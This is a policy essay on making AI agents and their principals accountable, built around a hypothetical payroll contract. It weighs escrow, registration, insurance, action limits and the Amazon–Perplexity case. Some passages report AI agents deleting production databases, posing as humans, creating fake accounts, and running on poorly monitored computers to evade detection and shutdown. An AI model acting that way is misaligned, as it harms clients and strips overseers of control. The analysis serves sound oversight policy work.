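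For now, the payroll client would be better off relying on a freelance platform's ratings, which at least can only be left after a payment. If the platform keeps 10%, faking a review through a sham $2,000 contract costs $200, while posting a fake review on the Base blockchain costs a fraction of a cent.

### Registration with a bond

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records matters such as the agent's function, its data permissions and the party responsible for it, and gives that party legal protections in return. Full registration also requires a surety bond, held by software on a blockchain, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes.

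Blycha and colleagues contrast Werbach's bond and dispute procedure, which take effect after an agent has exceeded its registered role, with their own "Autonomy Under Law" architecture. In their design, each party's software checks an act against signed legal terms before it happens, and can block the act or refer it to a human. If those terms barred the testing sub-agent from the live database, the check would prevent the loss of the pay records, while the bond would help pay to restore them.

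Both plans name a responsible party at registration, so both still rely partly on identity. The bond's advantage is that it can still pay if the name turns out to be false. Advance checks work only on systems whose owners have installed them.

### Insurance for agents

Insurance can cover losses much larger than a freelancer's deposit. The client's own cyber policy is most useful if the consultant has vanished, because the client can claim on it without finding the consultant. The consultant's professional policy helps only if the client can identify the consultant and show that they are liable.

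Neither policy will necessarily pay. In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS, an accident much like the one in the payroll example. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the case to urge companies to question their insurers. *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (Reuters, 2026) reports that MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their cyber policies, and that insurers are debating whether an autonomous AI system fits the usual definition of an attacker. The payroll client had given the agent a valid login, so the client's insurer might argue that there was no attack. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September think-tank report that found no clear standard and warned that policies that do not mention AI could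 lead to disputes.

Other insurers are excluding AI explicitly. ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has three generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. These exclusions matter less to the payroll client, because general liability policies usually do not cover lost data. But *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions are also spreading through professional policies, the kind a software consultant would buy.

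The law firm Ropes & Gray says that some insurers cap payouts for AI-related losses or make cover conditional on disclosing AI use. A consultant who hides the agent from the client may well hide it from the insurer too, and so have no cover when the client makes a claim.

Specialist cover is growing. Armilla, Munich Re and AXA XL insure particular AI failures, such as false outputs. The start-up AIUC tests agents against its own standard and bases its prices on how safe they are, according to Fortune (2025). ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, says it was the first company insured under a policy based on that standard. Another start-up, Harbor, plans to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). These products could suit the operator in Singapore, which could submit its agents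 for testing, but they are little use against a principal who wants to stay unknown.

### Limits on the action itself

In *Know Your Agent*, Tom Loosemore (2026) argues that organisations should check an agent's credentials when it presents them, but should also limit any action that could do serious harm. These limits still work when an agent uses a customer's own login and presents no credentials. Loosemore, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, wrote the August briefing mainly for public services and consumer businesses.

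Loosemore's four examples of such limits would all be useful in the payroll job:

| Limit | How the payroll client could apply it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | The software refuses any pay run that changes total pay by more than 2% | Small errors pass |
| Fresh confirmation | A manager approves the repair before it goes live | The manager may not understand the code |
| Receipt | The client keeps a record of every change, with the old version | It helps only after the event |
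| Undo | The client makes a backup and keeps the old software ready | It cannot recall stolen data |

In Loosemore's scheme, the confirmation request goes to the person the agent acts for. For the payroll job, that would be the consultant, who may be dishonest or may have let the agent answer such messages. The client should therefore ask its own manager for confirmation.

The client cannot undo a leak, so it has to limit access beforehand. It could give the contractor a copy of the software with data for 300 invented employees, and have its own staff install the finished repair. The contractor, human or agent, would never see a real bank account number. This takes staff time, and a few faults appear only with real data, but it protects the employees even if every identity check has failed.

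### Which losses still need a name

| Harm | Protection without a name | What still requires a named party |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor delivers nothing | Escrow | Little, if the client checks in time |
| An overtime error appears in December | Testing, a cap on pay changes, a deposit held until then | Any loss above the deposit |
| A sub-agent overwrites the pay records | No access to the live database, backups, the client's own insurance | Any uninsured loss |
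| A thief copies employees' bank details | Invented test data | Compensation, prosecution and finding out who has the data |
| An agent attacks someone who never hired it | The victim's own security and insurance | Almost any compensation from the person responsible |

The principal usually remains legally liable for damage above the deposit, but the client can collect only from someone it can find. Knowing who the principal is also helps protect the next client. A platform can keep a dishonest contractor's deposit and close the account, but unless it can connect that account to a person, the same principal can pay another deposit and return with a new agent.

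## Would agent registration withstand evasion?

Registration would work well for principals who are willing to be found, and would make hiding harder for some who are not. It would miss most agents that pose as humans, and would help a client very little when no human is in charge of the agent.

Suppose Canada requires anyone whose AI agent does paid work for a Canadian client to register the agent. A registry checks the principal's passport, links the principal to the agent's registration code, and gives the principal's name to any client with a documented claim. Platforms must ask every agent for its code, and a principal who fails to register faces a $5,000 fine. In each of the five cases below, an agent takes the $2,000 payroll contract and its testing sub-agent overwrites the pay records, causing a $60,000 loss.

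### An honest principal who registers

The consultant in Portugal registers the agent and connects it to the platform openly. After the loss, the client sends the code to the registry and receives the consultant's name and address. The signed grants show whose agent did the damage.

The client could get much of this without a registry, because the platform already has the consultant's passport on file. Registration adds more when the client and consultant deal directly. It also helps when an agent damages the systems of someone who never hired it and has no platform to ask.

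Registration does not ensure that the consultant can pay. Many countries require drivers to buy insurance for the same reason, and a registry could likewise refuse uninsured agents. That rule might be premature, though, because insurers are still deciding which AI losses to cover.

### A straw principal who registers for money

Suppose someone who controls an agent pays a student in Lisbon to register it. The student passes the identity check, so the registry lists the student as the principal, and the client gets the wrong person's name.

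The student may still be useful, because if the law holds whoever registers an agent liable for it, the client has someone to sue and the police have a witness who may know where the money came from. Liability should also raise what people charge for the use of their names, since a 1% chance of owing $60,000 costs $600 on average. But people under financial stress, whom North Korean groups already recruit, may accept a few hundred dollars without considering the risk.

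A rented name can also cover more contracts when agents do the work. Suppose the student charges $500 a month. A human team might complete two payroll repairs in that time, so the name would cost $250 per repair. An operator whose agents complete 50 would pay $10 per repair. If the registry limited each new principal to two ten-day contracts at a time, or about six a month, the cost would rise to $83. That is still only 4% of the fee, but the operator would need nine straw principals instead of one. Any of them might talk to the police, or share a device or bank account with another, which the registry could detect by comparing entries. The limit would also restrict honest operators with many contracts, so the registry would have to lift it for those who passed a closer review.

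The straw principal could also be a shell company. Some firms sell these without asking for ID, so the registry would have to identify the human owner itself.

### An undeclared agent behind a human's account

In the third case the consultant registers nothing, gives the agent the platform password and lets the client believe that a human is doing the work. If the account is in the consultant's real name, the client can still find and sue the consultant. Registration adds only the threat of a fine. It doesn't affect the contract, because neither the platform nor the client knows that there is an agent to ask about. The case is much worse if the account is also rented, because the client is then wrong about both the contractor's name and who has the login.

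*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. For 21 of them, it reports no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Platforms on which businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to those businesses, so the operator in Singapore might leave disclosure to the consultant.

The agents also differ in what they reveal to websites. Seven publish stable identifiers and internet addresses that a website can check. Six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs each request so that websites can verify its origin. Browser Use, another product in the index, advertises that its agent browses "like a human".

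Staufer and colleagues relied on public information and correspondence with developers and did not test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documents suggest. The survey is also nearly a year old and predates the EU's duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI. But if so few of the best-known products had a verifiable identity, a registry could not have relied on developers to supply one voluntarily. Staufer and colleagues suggest structured requirements may be needed.

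### How well websites can recognise an agent

Websites recognise much automated traffic. Hadfield and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human. But nobody can tell from such a count how many agents passed as people. Knowing that a visitor is software also doesn't help a website much, because so many legitimate visitors are software too.

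An agent is hardest to recognise when it works inside its user's own browser or phone. According to Loosemore, the website may then receive the same account details, cookies and device signals as it would from the user. Bot-detection tools can sometimes detect that software is at work, but they cannot reliably show whether the customer gave permission. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a login as evidence of who controls the account, not as proof that a human acted.

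A popular agent is easier to detect than a private one. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking Meta's new assistant from its shop in September 2026. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing. Yet Muse's users soon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" had broken Amazon's rules, so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of the visits. Amazon could compare many visits from the same product, whereas the payroll client sees only one contractor with one login.

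The client could guess from a contractor's speed or working hours that it is an undeclared agent, but nobody knows how common such agents are, so the client could not tell how many of its suspicions were false alarms. The client would do better to use the contract to forbid undisclosed AI and to limit what any contractor's login can do.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The law currently does little to help a business that wants agents to disclose that they are agents, as an American case shows. On 4 November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI start-up whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

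On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts, because Amazon had not authorised the access even if its customers had. The Ninth Circuit appeals court soon put the order on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports, and cancelled it on 4 August.

The appeals court's reasoning depended on how the assistant works. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted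 in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

The ruling covers only the federal and Californian anti-hacking laws, and the court assessed Amazon's chance of winning but did not decide the case. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose provider communicates directly with the website. The payroll agent may well be such an agent, because it runs on rented servers in Ireland and connects to the client's system from there. The operator who controls those servers could not safely assume that the ruling protects it.

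On 10 September the appeals court denied Amazon's request for another hearing and left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon now relies on contract law rather than hacking law, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

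The appeals court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so that route remains open. A shop may hesitate to enforce such terms against its own customers. The payroll client has less reason to hesitate, since it has one contractor and can make disclosure a condition of the $2,000 contract, but it still has to discover the breach.

The dispute also shows why an honest principal might not want to declare an agent. Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a business's decision not to deal with them. Declaring an agent lets a business turn it away when it might otherwise have got in. If clients use registration mainly to exclude agents, the consultant loses work by obeying the law. Registration is more likely to succeed if it gets an agent something it could not otherwise have, such as a proper login of its own.

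### A principal in a country that does not cooperate

Suppose next that the principal lives in a country whose authorities ignore requests from Canada. If the Canadian registry checked the passport itself, the client may learn the principal's real name. The client may learn nothing if the registry accepted an entry from that country's own register and the register's operators refuse to open it. Either way, a Canadian judgment is almost worthless unless the principal has assets in another country, and the principal can ignore the fine too.

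The registry could require such principals to appoint a representative in Canada who accepts liability. The client could then collect from the representative, but the representative would charge for the risk. If the chance of a $60,000 loss were 1%, the representative would have to charge more than $600, almost a third of the fee. Many honest programmers could not pay that and would lose work because of where they live, just as some honest customers lose their bank accounts.

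Limiting the contractor's access would reduce both this charge and the bond a client needs. If the contractor saw only invented test data, the largest plausible loss might fall to $6,000, and the charge for the same risk would be $60.

### When the fee is paid in cryptocurrency

Bank payments give authorities some hold over a principal they cannot reach in person, because the money has to go into an account that somebody opened. Cryptocurrency weakens that hold because it often involves no identity check. Hadfield and colleagues worry that a rogue agent shut out of ordinary finance could work in the informal economy and keep its earnings in hidden wallets.

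The contractor in the payroll job cannot switch to cryptocurrency without the client's agreement. The client pays the platform in dollars and would lose access to escrow and dispute procedures by paying privately. A careful client would refuse, so this form of evasion requires a client who is careless or also wants secrecy.

Most human principals also eventually need ordinary money for rent or food, so they have to exchange their coins somewhere. An exchange that checks its customers can make that difficult. These checks are much less effective against an agent that works for nobody, because the agent needs only computing power. If a hosting company accepts cryptocurrency, the agent never has to exchange its earnings.

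### An agent with no human in charge

An agent could lose its principal in ordinary ways. The consultant might die while the operator's bill is prepaid, or an operator might forget to close an agent that still has access to funds. Hadfield and colleagues also consider AIs that run themselves on poorly monitored computers to avoid detection. In the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench tests in 2025, models struggled to pass identity checks, but in the institute's July 2026 test a newer model created fake accounts. Opening an account that requires no documents is much easier than passing a live face check, so the newer result does not show that the agent could join a freelance platform by itself.

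The agent would probably need to borrow a person's identity to take the payroll contract through a platform with such checks. Investigators might find that person, but there would be nobody else to pursue. If the client hired the agent directly and checked nothing, there might be no human to pursue.

Registration helps if the agent once had a principal. The registry could require a human to renew each entry every few months. It could also hold the last registered principal responsible until that person reported that the agent had stopped, which would give owners a reason to shut down agents they no longer use. If nobody ever registered an agent, the only benefit would be that a client could turn it away for lack of a valid code.

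After an agent causes damage, the immediate task is to stop it, since there may be nobody to sue. If the company that developed its model also runs the model on its own servers, that company can cut off the agent's access. Almost all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a few companies could stop most of today's leading commercial agents.

Model providers could not stop an agent that runs on an openly downloadable model, because they cannot withdraw copies of the model that people already have. But the agent still needs a computer. If it runs on a rented server and an investigator traces it there, the hosting company can switch the server off. Investigators would have to find any other running copies of the agent one by one. Identity checks by hosting companies would matter more here than in the other four cases, because they might lead to whoever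 first rented the server. They would not help if the agent runs on a privately owned computer or one it has broken into.

The client can recover its $60,000 only from its own insurance, from any funds the authorities seize, or from the person who lent the identity.

### If only the honest register

Straw principals, undeclared agents and agents without an owner all support the objection that the people who register will mostly be those who would have answered for their agents anyway. The registry would then create work for honest people and hold little information about everyone else.

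This is largely true of a voluntary registry. Defenders of a compulsory one can reply that if the duty leads almost every honest principal to register, an agent without a code probably has a principal with something to hide. Authorities can also punish the failure to register without first proving theft or fraud.

An invented example shows how strong the reply is. Suppose that 1,000 agents and 9,000 humans are looking for contracts. 950 of the agents have honest principals and 50 have dishonest ones, and for simplicity all the humans are honest. If registration is voluntary, 20% of the honest principals register and none of the dishonest ones do. If it is mandatory, 98% of the honest principals register, and 40% of the dishonest ones register through straw principals.

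| | Voluntary | Compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| Registered agents, honest | 190 | 931 |
| Registered agents, dishonest | 0 | 20 |
| Unregistered agents, honest | 760 | 19 |
| Unregistered agents, dishonest | 50 | 30 |
| Dishonest share of unregistered agents | 6% | 61% |
| Dishonest share of all unregistered contractors, including humans | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The duty to register makes a missing code ten times as informative, but only to someone who knows that the contractor is an agent. A client that cannot tell agents from humans learns almost nothing from a missing code. In this example, 2% of registered agents are dishonest, so an unregistered contractor would even look safer to that client than a registered agent.

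The 61% figure also depends on nearly all honest principals registering. If 90% of them registered instead of 98%, the figure would fall to 24%, because the unregistered group would include many people who had forgotten or had never heard of the rule. Registration therefore needs to be easy and the duty well known before clients can draw conclusions from a missing code.

Punishment works only on people the authorities can find. Suppose registration costs the consultant $300 in fees and lost contracts. A $5,000 fine outweighs that if the chance of having to pay it is above 6%. This might well persuade a consultant with a real name on the account and a career to protect to register, but not someone who hides behind a rented identity and plans to sell the payroll data for $20,000. A platform could punish an anonymous principal by keeping the escrowed fee, but it would need strong proof that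 an agent did the work, or honest humans would lose their pay.

The reply therefore holds best where agents have to use a separate connection built for software, because the client's system can immediately detect a request without a valid code and refuse it. It is weak where an agent can log in as a person.

Requiring a credential from every person or agent that wants access to the payroll system would remove that weakness. But the student in Lisbon could still get a credential, so the client would also need the limits on its own database.
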